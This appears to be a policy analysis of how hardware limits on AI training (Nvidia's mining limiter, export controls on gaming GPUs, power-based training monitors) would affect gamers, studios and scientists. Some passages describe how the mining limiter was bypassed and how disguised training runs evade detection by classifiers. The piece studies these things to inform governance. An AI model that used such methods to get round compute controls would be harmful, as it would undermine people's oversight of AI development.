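Miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying gaming cards in large numbers in early 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage. To leave more cards for gamers, Nvidia put a limiter on its new GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale that February. Wuebbling (2021) announced in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* that the card's driver, the software through which programs use it, would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by around 50 percent. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards, called CMP, which had no display outputs.

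Ethereum miners earned rewards by guessing numbers until one produced a result below a target. To test a guess, a miner's computer combined the number with a block of transactions and scrambled them into a 128-byte value. It used that value to choose a place in a dataset of more than 4 gigabytes, read 128 bytes there, and mixed them into the value. It repeated this lookup and mixing 64 times. Each guess required reading 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes, so memory bandwidth limited the mining speed. The RTX 3060 moves 360 gigabytes per second, enough for about 44 million guesses, or 44 megahashes, per second.

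Measured speeds were close to this. According to bit-tech's *GeForce RTX 3060 hash rate unleashed by development driver* (2021), the German site HardwareLuxx tested one card and measured 21.7 megahashes per second with the limiter and just over 41 without it, a cut of about 47 percent. PC Gamer's *Nvidia pulls dev driver that bypasses mining limiter* puts the full speed at about 50, which is more than the memory allows at its standard setting, so the figure probably refers to cards with faster memory settings.

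Nvidia was confident that users could not remove the limiter. TechRadar's *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* quotes its claim of a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the firmware (the basic software stored on the card). At launch, AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* had judged Ethereum mining easy to detect but a block in the driver fragile. The limiter failed within weeks, partly because Nvidia mistakenly released a developer driver that lacked the full limiting code. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reports that the protection relied on signature checks. These checks confirm that a driver comes from Nvidia, so they could not block a driver that Nvidia released by mistake.

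Even a working limiter left mining profitable. Broekhuijsen reported in *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* that a limited card could bring in as much as $7 a day. At that rate, a miner would recover the card's $329 list price in 47 days, although few buyers could find one at that price.

IT Pro's *Nvidia's RTX 3060 GPU will self-throttle if used for crypto mining* reported that Nvidia would not confirm at launch whether later cards would have the limiter. In May 2021 Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labelled "Lite Hash Rate". Ethereum abandoned mining in September 2022, which left the limiter without a purpose, and Nvidia's next generation of gaming cards did not have one.

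The trial provides little evidence about harm to other users. In the announcement, Wuebbling mentions weather simulation, gene sequencing, deep learning and robotics among the uses of Nvidia's GPUs, but gives no test results for any of them. One reader commented under Broekhuijsen's article that false alarms might slow down Blender, but did not report having seen this happen.

Such mistakes were probably rare, because Ethereum mining is an unusual computation. It reads small pieces of data from random places across several gigabytes, keeps the memory running at full speed for hours, and does arithmetic only on whole numbers. Path tracing also reads from scattered places in memory, but it works mostly with floating-point numbers and gets much of its data from the chip's caches.

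### Why training is a harder target

Every Ethereum miner had to compute the same function. If a miner changed one step, the other computers on the network would reject the answer, so the limiter's designers could target that one function. Developers who train neural networks, however, can change the layers, the batch size, the number format or the update rule and still get a useful model. A limiter for training would have to detect features that are hard to remove, such as the backward pass and the parameter update, and Nvidia would have to revise it as methods changed.

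Nvidia wanted to slow all Ethereum mining, whether the miner owned one card or a thousand, whereas MIRI's draft treaty restricts only large training runs. A card cannot reliably measure how many others are training the same neural network. A limiter that slowed all training would also slow a game that trains a radiance cache and a chemistry program that refits its force field, though neither comes near the treaty's approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

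A false alarm would also slow a program immediately, with no inspector to review it. If a limiter halves the card's speed and wrongly flags a share f of a program's work, the program takes 1 + f times as long. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of work that was not training. With that error rate, a limiter would make such work take about 3 percent longer on average. But errors tend to concentrate in particular programs, and a program that the limiter flagged constantly would take twice as long.

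Halving a card's speed also does less against AI than it might against mining. Nvidia only had to make gaming cards a worse deal so that miners would buy a different product, while a treaty that forbids training has to prevent it. A cluster of 16 H100s with a limiter that halved its speed would reach 10^22 FLOP in 14.6 days instead of 7.3. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of three each year. At that rate, they would cancel out the limiter in less than eight months.

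A card could restrict the parts of the chip that neural networks use most instead of trying to recognize programs. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, tested this on a simulated A100. They compared operations from language model inference with six small sample programs from Nvidia, which cover scientific computing, graphics and format conversion. Four limits on the chip's internal memory slowed the language model operations far more than the other programs. One of the four also slowed a simulation that updates each point of a grid from its neighbors. Switching off some of the chip's cores slowed nearly everything.

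The exception is a concern for climate and airflow simulation, which updates grids in a similar way. Small sample programs run at their default settings are weak evidence about a complete program such as GROMACS. A quantum chemistry program made up largely of matrix products would probably slow down about as much as a language model, since the chip does much the same work for both.

### Weak arithmetic in gaming cards

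Nvidia's gaming cards already have permanent limits on two kinds of arithmetic. Recent GeForce cards do 64-bit arithmetic at one sixty-fourth of their 32-bit rate. This limit began as a product decision. In 2010, the GeForce GTX 480 ran 64-bit arithmetic at an eighth of its 32-bit rate, while a data center card with the same chip design ran it at half. Newer gaming chips contain very few 64-bit units. Games hardly use the format, so few players notice.

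The cost to simulation depends on a program's arithmetic intensity. An RTX 5070 has a 64-bit peak of about 0.48 trillion FLOP/s and a memory bandwidth of 672 gigabytes per second. The roofline model then gives these upper limits, in trillions of FLOP/s:

| 64-bit computation | FLOP per byte | Limit set by memory | Limit on the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse matrix times a vector | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
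| Grid update from 5 points | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Fourier transform of a 512³ grid | about 1.4 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| Product of two 1,024 × 1,024 matrices | 85 | 57 | 0.48 |

The weak 64-bit units do not slow an engineer's sparse solver, because it is memory-bound even on this card. They double the time for the Fourier transform and slow programs that multiply large matrices far more. Researchers who can do most of their arithmetic in 32 bits, as GROMACS users do, largely avoid the problem. They can also plan for a permanent limit before they buy a card, but they could not plan for a limiter's false alarms.

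Tensor cores could make up for some of the missing 64-bit speed. An RTX 5070's tensor cores perform about 247 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The newer Ozaki scheme emulates a 64-bit matrix product with up to 16 8-bit integer matrix products, so the card could in theory reach about 15 trillion FLOP/s, about 30 times its normal 64-bit rate. If a regulator required manufacturers to weaken tensor cores to hinder AI, owners of gaming cards would lose this substitute too.

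Nvidia's other limit is on the tensor cores, which multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in either 16 or 32 bits. Recent GeForce cards run at half speed when they add in 32 bits, while workstation cards with the same chip design do not. When adding in 32 bits, the GeForce RTX 3090 reaches 71 trillion operations per second, and the RTX A6000, which Pixar used in its benchmark, reaches 155 trillion.

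This limit mainly affects training. Long sums in 16 bits lose small terms. Just above 2,048, the format can represent only every second whole number, so adding 0.9 to 2,048 gives 2,048 again. Developers therefore usually add in 32 bits when they train, while many finished networks work acceptably with 16-bit sums. The limit probably exists to protect sales of workstation cards, and it only doubles the time a training run spends on matrix products. It also makes a card's official capacity ambiguous. The RTX 5090, Nvidia's top gaming card, is rated at 419 trillion operations per second with 16-bit sums and about 210 trillion with 32-bit sums. A cluster would need 38 of these cards to reach the capacity of 16 H100s by the first figure and 76 by the second.

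### A license that bans data center use

In late 2017, Nvidia added a clause to its GeForce driver license that forbade using the drivers in data centers. The clause exempted blockchain processing, so a data center could use the cards to mine cryptocurrency but not to run molecular dynamics. Nvidia said it had not designed gaming cards for the heat and constant use of a data center. The exemption weakens that explanation, since miners also run their cards around the clock.

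The clause raises costs for people who would otherwise have put cheap cards in shared machines, such as molecular dynamics groups. It does not slow any program. Nvidia said it did not intend to prohibit noncommercial or research uses below "data center scale", but it did not define that scale. A laboratory with a few cards under a desk was unlikely to be affected, while a university that wanted to put a hundred in its computing center had to rely on Nvidia's goodwill or buy data center cards at several times the price.

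Film studios and cloud companies could not rely on the assurance for researchers, because their use is commercial. An artist who wanted to rent a GeForce card by the hour might therefore find fewer companies offering one. Volunteers who run Folding@home at home were unaffected. As a way to restrict AI, the clause is too broad because it covers a render farm in a data center, and too narrow because it does not cover a neural network trained in an office.

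### Gaming chips that would be weak at AI

In *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, Ning and Wentzlaff (2025) investigated whether better rules could steer chip makers toward gaming chips that are "inherently limited in AI performance". US export controls limit a chip's total processing performance, bandwidth and performance relative to its area. They took many possible designs that comply with those limits and estimated how fast each would run a language model.

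The best compliant designs were 4 percent faster than a restricted baseline chip at reading a prompt and 27 percent faster at generating text. This difference fits the roofline model, since reading a prompt is mostly compute-bound and a cap on arithmetic leaves little room for improvement. Generating text one piece at a time is usually memory-bound, so a designer can speed it up without adding arithmetic units.

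A cap on arithmetic speed alone predicts AI performance poorly, because two chips with the same peak speed can perform very differently in practice. When Ning and Wentzlaff added constraints on the chip's architecture, the spread of performance among permitted designs became up to 42.4 times narrower. A regulator who can predict performance this closely can use a smaller safety margin, which would catch fewer gaming chips. In *Computer Architecture Under Economic Constraints*, Ning (2025) argues for such "architecture-first" rules partly because they would have fewer side effects.

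These results are about inference, and they may not carry over to training. A chip with slow memory would be bad at generating text, but it could still train reasonably well, given the high arithmetic intensity of training. The side effects would depend on which part of the chip the designer weakened:

| Weakened part | AI work it would slow | Other work it would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor cores | training, reading prompts | upscaling, denoising, emulated 64-bit arithmetic |
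| Memory bandwidth | generating text | sparse solvers, climate and airflow simulation |
| Memory capacity | training and running large networks | film rendering, large simulations, high-resolution video |
| Links between cards | training large networks | simulations divided among several cards |

Slowing the connections between cards would harm other users the least, because games, rendering and most molecular dynamics hardly use those connections. Nvidia already dropped its fast card-to-card connection from gaming cards with the RTX 40 series in 2022. A developer could still train a network that fits on one card, but this matters little if the goal is to stop only large training runs. Training methods in which cards rarely exchange results would weaken the restriction.

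Weak tensor cores would restrict AI more directly but would also make the chip worse for games. Training Müller and colleagues' radiance cache took 1.1 milliseconds per frame on an RTX 3090. If tensor cores ran at an eighth of their speed and training time grew in proportion, training would take 8.8 milliseconds, more than half the time available per frame at 60 frames per second. Upscaling and frame generation would also suffer.

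A chip maker could preserve upscaling for game players by adding a separate unit that runs only approved upscaling networks, much as a card's video encoder handles only certain formats. A chemist whose simulation uses a neural force field would still lose access to the tensor cores, and so would a studio that trains its own network to preview a scene's lighting.

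## Effects of US export controls on gamers, studios and laboratories

The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, largely to slow Chinese development of military AI. In October 2023 it extended these controls to Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, then the fastest gaming card. This is the closest real case of an AI restriction affecting people who do not train AI models. The card's price in China doubled within days. Nvidia later sold versions there that were only a little slower for gamers but could be considerably slower for film studios and some simulation users.

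### The performance limit and the exception

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, rates chips by "total processing performance". For each number format, it multiplies the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, by the format's length in bits, and uses the highest result. An H100 has a peak rate of 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its rating is 990 × 16 = 15,840.

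A chip rated at 4,800 or more, about 30 percent of an H100, is controlled whatever its purpose. Some weaker chips are controlled too, but only if they are "designed or marketed for use in datacenters", as Arnold & Porter's *Higher Fences and an Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains. The RTX 4090 does about 661 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a rating of 5,285, which is 10 percent over the limit. No other gaming card then on sale reached 4,800. The rating comes from the tensor cores, which games use mainly for upscaling and similar effects.

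Gaming cards above the limit can qualify for an exception. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify the Bureau at least 25 days before shipping to China. The notice must include documents on how the maker designed and marketed the chip. The Bureau can then allow the sale or require a license application.

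This procedure is impractical for almost everyone who buys a gaming card. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available* limits each notice to one end user and bars distributors from taking part. A studio that ordered fifty cards directly for its own artists might be able to use it, but a shop cannot name its future customers. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the rule that created the exception, the Bureau expected about 3,000 notices a year, which would cover at most 3,000 buyers.

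### Prices in late 2023

The RTX 4090 went on sale in China in October 2022 at 12,999 yuan. TweakTown (2023) put its price at about 26,000 yuan on October 19, 2023, two days after the US government announced the rule. TechCentral reported prices of up to 29,000 yuan, nearly $4,000, on the shopping site Taobao, where retailers were starting to withdraw the card. Tom's Hardware's *China Prices for RTX 4090 Cards Double* cites a survey of Chinese online shops that found the card sold out or marked up to twice its launch price.

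All this happened before the restriction began on November 17, so the first price jump reflects an expected shortage. AleksandarK reported in *NVIDIA is Rushing GeForce RTX 4090 Orders to China Before Export Restrictions* that Nvidia was hurrying shipments and its card manufacturers were working at full capacity to beat the deadline. The figures are asking prices and don't show how many gamers paid them. AI developers were probably bidding for the same cards.

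Some buyers switched to AMD. Its Radeon RX 7900 XTX has a rating of about 1,965, far below the limit, but it also became scarce. TechPowerUp (2023) reported that Chinese customers who could not get an RTX 4090 were buying AMD's top cards faster than AMD could supply them, and expected the shortage to last into early 2024. Unlike gamers, who can change brands easily, studios and laboratories cannot switch if their software runs only on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system.

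American buyers may also have paid more. On the day the restriction began, the cheapest RTX 4090 at the retailer Newegg cost $1,899, 19 percent above the list price, and the next cheapest cost $1,999. Tom's Hardware's *You know what's NOT a Black Friday deal?* links the rise to the export rule, although holiday shoppers and AI buyers could have pushed prices up without the rule.

It isn't clear that officials meant to include the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 4090 Subject to China Export Restrictions Starting November 17* (2023) calls it "a perhaps unintended casualty" and describes confusion over whether the rule applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public how to define more specifically the chips "not designed or marketed" for data centers, and how to cover only those that raise concerns about large-scale AI training.

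### What the slower cards lost

At the end of December 2023, ten weeks after prices doubled, Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D for China at the original price of 12,999 yuan. It had 11 percent fewer active cores than the RTX 4090, which lowered its rating to 4,707. Nvidia also replaced its RTX 6000 Ada workstation card, rated 5,828, in China with the RTX 5880 Ada, which has 24 percent less arithmetic capacity and a rating of 4,434.

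Nvidia cut the next generation more selectively. The RTX 5090D, released in January 2025, kept all the general cores and memory of the RTX 5090, but its tensor cores were 29 percent slower, which reduced its rating from 6,704 to about 4,750. The US government then began to restrict chips by memory bandwidth as well. That is probably why the next version, the RTX 5090D V2 of August 2025, has 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second instead of 1,792.

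The table shows the most performance a program could lose on each Chinese card, compared with the full version, if it depended entirely on one part of the chip. Most programs depend on several parts and lose less.

| Limiting part | Typical work | RTX 4090D | RTX 5880 Ada | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General cores | molecular dynamics, shaders | 11% | 24% | none | none |
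| Memory bandwidth | sparse solvers, grid simulation | none | none | none | 25% |
| Tensor cores | neural networks, emulated 64-bit arithmetic | 11% | 24% | 29% | 29% |
| Memory capacity | large film scenes and simulations | none | none | none | 25% |

An independent test of games fits this pattern. *Обзор видеоускорителя Nvidia GeForce RTX 5090D v2* (Воробьев, 2026), a Russian review of one maker's version of the card, found it slower than the full RTX 5090 only at high resolutions, by about 5 percent, which a player would have trouble noticing.

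Воробьев concludes that the RTX 5090D V2's limits matter mainly for current AI models. That seems right for games, but it seems to understate the effect on simulation. A memory-bound sparse solver could take a third longer on the V2 than on a full RTX 5090, and a film scene that needs 28 gigabytes would fit in the full card's memory but not in the V2's. The first RTX 5090D would have caused neither problem. When regulators began to restrict memory, a limit meant for AI also began to affect simulation users.

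Studios fared worse with the workstation cards. A renderer limited by the card's cores would take up to 31 percent longer on an RTX 5880 Ada than on an RTX 6000 Ada. A studio could make up the difference by buying about 131 cards for every 100 it had planned, along with the electricity and rack space for the additional cards.

### University purchases

C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese government records for purchases of restricted chips. It found that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 of them, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. The chips averaged about $30,000 each, so most were probably data center chips. The institutions bought them as part of multimillion-dollar contracts, through companies that lacked the usual credentials. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defense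 industry.

Those ties support the regulators' concern that a university purchase can serve military research. They don't show what any of the chips computed, since a university with defense contracts may also employ chemists who simulate proteins. The records also can't be used to measure harm to civilian science, because they list only successful purchases and omit laboratories that gave up, waited a year or went back to CPUs.

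Large simulations were also partly a target of the controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security names exascale supercomputing (10^18 operations per second) alongside AI as a way to develop weapons of mass destruction. A separate license requirement covers chips bound for a supercomputer in China, and the exception for gaming cards does not override it. A Chinese climate center that lost access to hardware may therefore have been affected intentionally, rather than as a side effect of an AI rule, because the US government wanted to restrict machines that could also simulate weapons. The Bureau did, however, ask for advice on exempting data centers that do purely commercial work.

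### The dispute over gaming cards

Regulators have a plausible reason to worry about gaming cards. *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group, concludes that Chinese developers probably already use these cards for small and medium AI jobs. It cites news reports of workshops that add memory to the cards or rebuild them to fit in servers, and of resellers who stockpile them.

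IAPS simulated how many gaming cards a determined buyer could collect by 2035. It estimated hundreds of thousands, possibly millions, although better enforcement could cut the number to about a third. A top gaming card cost less than a tenth as much as a data center chip and offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar, but data center chips would still train large models about three times as fast.

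A rough calculation supports the concern. An RTX 4090 does about 165 trillion 16-bit operations per second with 32-bit sums. If 100,000 of them ran at 30 percent of that rate, they would reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in 23 days. Sustaining 30 percent would take substantial engineering because gaming cards lack fast links to each other.

But IAPS estimates that such a stockpile of gaming cards would have at most about a fifth of the computing power of China's own AI chips. It would be enough to replicate GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which is now far behind the best systems. IAPS thinks a major effort to collect gaming cards would make sense mainly if Chinese factories failed to produce enough AI chips.

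Smuggling even a small share of chips could greatly reduce the US lead over China in AI computing power. *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that with a complete ban on AI chip exports, the United States would acquire 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026. If smugglers diverted 4 percent of planned US chip production, the ratio would fall to between 11 and 12. The estimate covers data center chips, but the same concern makes officials hesitate to exempt gaming cards completely.

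Even so, IAPS advises the US government to keep the distinction between data center and consumer chips for now, because it knows of no technical definition that chip designers could not exploit. It would prefer that officials track where gaming cards go and refuse the exception to buyers on US restriction lists and for any future card highly suitable for large AI jobs. It also suggests that makers design gaming cards to differ more clearly from data center chips. Ning and Wentzlaff studied similar chips with weak AI performance.

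According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of comments on the original 2022 rule, one of companies' two main objections was that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace American ones. IFP doubts this for AI chips because Chinese factories can't make enough of them. In the gaming market, the reported beneficiary in late 2023 was AMD, an American company.

The other objection was that the rules were so complicated that small firms would refuse legal sales to be safe. The Bureau disagreed that only a few specialists could understand the rules, but simplified them anyway. Some evidence for this objection comes from American shops. According to TweakTown's *Micro Center starts asking RTX 5090 buyers for ID* (2026), the retailer asks buyers for ID and wants them to sign a declaration that they won't export the card. Federal guidance encourages precautions against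 diversion, but no federal rule appears to require the declaration.

The evidence from games suggests the limit of 4,800 was a tolerable compromise for players once the slower cards arrived. Players were worst off in the ten weeks before that. A longer delay before the rule took effect would have let Nvidia prepare a replacement, but the Bureau had rejected a six-month delay for the 2022 rule because Chinese buyers could have used it to stockpile equipment. The reported rush of RTX 4090 shipments suggests this worry was reasonable.

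The Bureau also raised the idea of exempting chips that could not join large training clusters. In its example, up to 256 AI chips could exchange data quickly as a group, but the group could send or receive no more than 1 gigabyte per second externally. This limit would not affect gamers or film renderers, and most molecular dynamics simulations would fit on one chip. But it would severely hamper a climate model like ICON, which needed at least 2,048 chips for its finest grid.

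### The rules in late 2026

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* relaxed US policy on some AI chips. It replaced a presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review, under certain conditions, for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. The H200 has the same 16-bit rate as the H100, so its rating is more than twice that of an RTX 5090. A Chinese AI company may now get permission to buy an H200, although the rules still obstruct sales of the much less powerful RTX 5090, a gaming card.

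Studios outside China can also fall under the rules if they have Chinese owners. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) describes guidance from May confirming that exporters need a license to send advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even one outside China. A European game studio owned by a Chinese company could therefore need to use the 25-day notification to import RTX 5090s for its developers.

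Until November 2026, a Chinese studio or laboratory could legally rent restricted chips in a foreign data center. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, traces this position to official opinions from 2009 and 2014. A rule that took effect on November 19 narrows what is allowed. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security, says the agency wants to bring remote access into line with the controls on shipments.

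The new license requirement applies to chips for data centers that provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That equals about 758 H100s or 1,790 RTX 5090s, far more than a typical render job or protein simulation needs. But if the total covers all of a data center's Chinese customers, as Morrison Foerster's wording suggests, a small Chinese studio's access could depend on how much computing power Chinese AI companies rent from the same data center.

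Nvidia has added its own restriction, a quota of 51 percent non-Chinese use for its cloud partners, according to Downing (2026) in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. Downing also reports that both rented chips and export-compliant cards are running short for Chinese buyers.

The November rule also extends license requirements for advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. The exception for gaming cards predates this change, and its November 2024 wording ties it to older lists of countries. It is therefore uncertain whether a shop in São Paulo can import RTX 5090s as freely as before.

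China's government has also contributed to the shortage. IFP reported that in 2025 the government banned purchases of the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia had slowed down for the Chinese market. There were similar reports about the RTX 5090D V2, but the card maker Colorful denied that any ban existed, according to *Colorful Says China Never Actually Banned the RTX 5090 D v2* (Mujtaba, 2026).

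### Differences from a worldwide limit

Chinese buyers could buy from AMD, wait for a slower Nvidia card, or buy from a smuggler, but a worldwide limit would remove these alternatives. C4ADS traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Smugglers need a market where they can buy the chips legally. If a treaty capped production worldwide, as MIRI's draft could, gamers and AI developers would compete for the same limited supply, and prices might stay high for much longer than they did in 2023.

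A worldwide limit on the cards' design might harm gamers less than the Chinese case suggests. In 2023, Nvidia had only weeks to respond and did so by disabling parts of a finished chip. With several years' notice, it could design a generation of chips around the limit and use the space saved on tensor cores for parts that matter more to games.

The export controls provide no direct evidence about monitoring, because they restrict who can buy a chip and leave most owners free to use it as they like. Nobody in China had to register an RTX 4090, declare a simulation in advance or explain an unusual power reading to an inspector. People who already owned the card in November 2023 could keep using it for rendering or for training neural networks.

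## What misclassification would cost

A monitor that looks for AI training can make two mistakes. It can flag permitted work, such as a render job or a protein simulation, or it can miss a training run. Its expected cost is the number of each mistake times what one such mistake costs:

cost = N(1 − p)f × a + Np(1 − d) × m

Here N is the number of jobs, p is the share that are training runs, f is the false alarm rate and d is the detection rate. The average false alarm costs a, and the average missed training run costs m.

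### Choosing the alarm threshold

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier gives each job a probability q of being training, and whoever runs the monitor decides how high q must be to raise an alarm. An alarm on permitted work costs a, and the chance of that is 1 − q. Leaving a training run alone costs m, and the chance of that is q. The alarm is therefore the cheaper choice when

q > a / (a + m)

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50 percent if a miss costs as much as a false alarm, and 1 percent if a miss costs 99 times as much.

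Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator searching for secret training to accept more false alarms, and a cloud provider to set a higher threshold to avoid flagging legitimate customers. The provider loses business over false alarms but bears almost none of the danger from a missed training run, so its threshold will probably be too high from the public's point of view.

The probability also has to be adjusted for how common training is on the cluster. Rahman and Tajdari weighted their data so that training and other work counted equally. If only 1 percent of a cluster's jobs are training, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 8 percent, because odds of 9 to 1 from the score multiplied by prior odds of 1 to 99 give odds of 1 to 11.

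Some researchers set thresholds without estimating how much harm either error would do. Kimpson set the threshold so that 5 percent of a set of declared recordings could exceed it. For one classifier, nearly all of those recordings scored exactly zero, so the threshold was also zero. A single vote for "training" among 500 decision trees was then enough to flag any work that the classifier had already labeled as AI.

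Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier often missed training that updates only a few added parameters and hides the updates among a lot of inference. To catch more of it without adding false alarms, they added a rule that relabels such a recording as training if its power dips deeply enough, and chose the lowest threshold at which the rule relabeled none of their permitted recordings. Detection rose from between 48 and 88 percent to at least 98 percent in a classifier trained on other disguises. But this method guarantees no additional false alarms only on the recordings used to choose the threshold. When they chose it on some recordings and tested it on others, the rule did add false alarms.

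### Rare training and wrong alarms

Rahman and Tajdari's published rates are 98.9 percent detection and 3.06 percent false alarms. Suppose these rates apply to whole jobs, and a monitor checks a million of them:

| Share of jobs that are training | Right alarms | Wrong alarms | Missed training | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 989 | 30,569 | 11 | 3% |
| 1% | 9,890 | 30,294 | 110 | 25% |
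| 10% | 98,900 | 27,540 | 1,100 | 78% |
| 50% | 494,500 | 15,300 | 5,500 | 97% |

The classifier is the same in every row. When training is rare, even a small error rate on other work produces more false alarms than correct ones. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 percent of alarms in their tests were right, but 867 of their 1,404 runs were training. If 1 percent of jobs are training, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 percent for half the alarms to be right, and to 0.11 percent for nine in ten to be right.

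An alarm counts as "right" here if the job trained a network, even if that training was permitted. Training runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval under MIRI's draft treaty, so most of the 9,890 right alarms would probably also concern permitted work. A student training a small image classifier therefore has as much reason as a chemist to want a better monitor.

The estimate of 110 missed runs is also optimistic, because the 98.9 percent detection rate comes from a classifier that was trained on examples of every disguise in the test. When Rahman and Tajdari left the hardest kind of disguise out of the training data, detection of that kind fell to 42.6 percent. In that kind, the evader had studied an earlier version of the classifier. If all 10,000 training jobs used it, the monitor would miss 5,740 of them.

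### From 30-second windows to whole jobs

The published rates describe 30-second windows, but most jobs last much longer. An hour contains 120 such windows. If errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an hour of permitted work would be 1 − (1 − 0.0306)^120, or 98 percent, and nearly every overnight simulation would set off the monitor.

Requiring repeated flags would solve this problem if errors really were independent. Under Kimpson's rule, an alarm starts only when three of five consecutive windows exceed the threshold. The chance that at least three of five windows are wrong is

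10f³(1 − f)² + 5f⁴(1 − f) + f⁵

which is about 0.027 percent for f = 0.0306. An hour has 116 groups of five consecutive windows, so the chance of a false alarm would be at most 3.2 percent.

The rule seems to reduce detection only slightly. Kimpson tested versions from two of three windows to five of five on a declared-work check. Every version detected all 188 periods of training hidden within text generation, the shortest of which lasted 5.1 seconds. The windows were five seconds long and started one second apart, so a monitor with 30-second windows would react more slowly.

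Errors are not independent, though, because a simulation repeats the same operations for hours. One window looks much like the next, so a classifier that misjudges one will probably misjudge the others. For example, one of the published classifiers that Kimpson tested flagged every window of prompt reading.

A false alarm rate of 3.06 percent could therefore mean that the monitor occasionally flags half a minute of every program's activity, or that it flags one program in 33 all day. Requiring repeated flags would eliminate almost all the false alarms in the first case but none in the second. If a monitor flags 20 percent of a program's windows at random, a group of five windows has a 6 percent chance of containing at least three flags. That chance rises to 50 percent if the monitor flags half the windows, and to 94 percent if it flags 80 percent of them.

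The remaining false alarms would then fall on a few fields. Suppose a group of programs makes up 5 percent of the permitted jobs in the example with 1 percent training, and all 30,294 false alarms fall on it. The monitor would flag 61 percent of that group's jobs and no other permitted jobs. Likely candidates include quantum chemistry, radio astronomy and simulations that refit a neural force field. If a regulator published only the average rate, the public would not see this concentration.

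### Inquiries, pauses and disclosure

The burden of a false alarm depends mostly on how it is followed up. Kimpson points out that an alarm may have an innocent explanation, such as an honest mistake or a necessary change of plan. If an inspector and the user each spent two hours settling the matter, the 30,294 false alarms would take about 121,000 hours, roughly a year's work for 67 people. That would be a real expense for a regulator but a minor burden for each user, unless the same user got an alarm every week.

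An inquiry could take longer if the inspector needed detailed measurements. Rahman and Tajdari cite a method that reads a GPU's internal counters with an Nvidia profiling tool and adds 1,200 to 5,300 percent to the running time. With that slowdown, a ten-minute sample of a simulation would take between 2 hours 10 minutes and 9 hours.

Pausing the job wastes computing time, which can be valued at rental prices. *JANC* (2025), which presents a program for simulating chemically reacting gases, prices an A100 at about $0.24 per hour. *Interpolation-supplemented lattice Boltzmann simulation of thermal convection on non-uniform meshes* (2025) prices the same chip at 7 yuan, or about a dollar, per hour. Stopping 16 A100s for a day would therefore waste between roughly $90 and $400. Stopping the 20,480 chips that the ICON climate model used on JUPITER would waste about $118,000 a day even at the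 lower price, and those chips are newer and more expensive than A100s.

For many users, the delay matters more than the price of the chips. A weather forecast that arrives a day late is useless. A studio close to a release date may have dozens of artists waiting for frames to render. A long simulation loses less, because it can usually continue from its last saved state.

Disclosure is different because nobody can undo it. A monitor that reads only power, temperature and similar measurements has no access to a program's code or data, which Rahman and Tajdari present as a main advantage of their method. A false alarm can remove that protection. To show that a job was innocent, a chemist might have to hand over unpublished code, and a studio might have to show scenes from an unreleased film. An hourly rate can't measure the harm, which could range from nothing, if the inspector is discreet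 and the work is about to come out anyway, to the loss of a lead that a research group spent three years building.

Inspectors can reduce the exposure by reading code at the owner's site, or by rerunning part of a job on a sealed machine and keeping only the result. But the owner still has to trust the inspector, and a small studio has less power to negotiate terms than a large AI company.

### Doing without the GPU

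The most serious consequence of misclassification is that the user loses the hardware, because the operator has to switch it off or move it somewhere the user can't go. Most scientific programs can run on CPUs instead, so how much the user loses depends on how much slower the programs run there.

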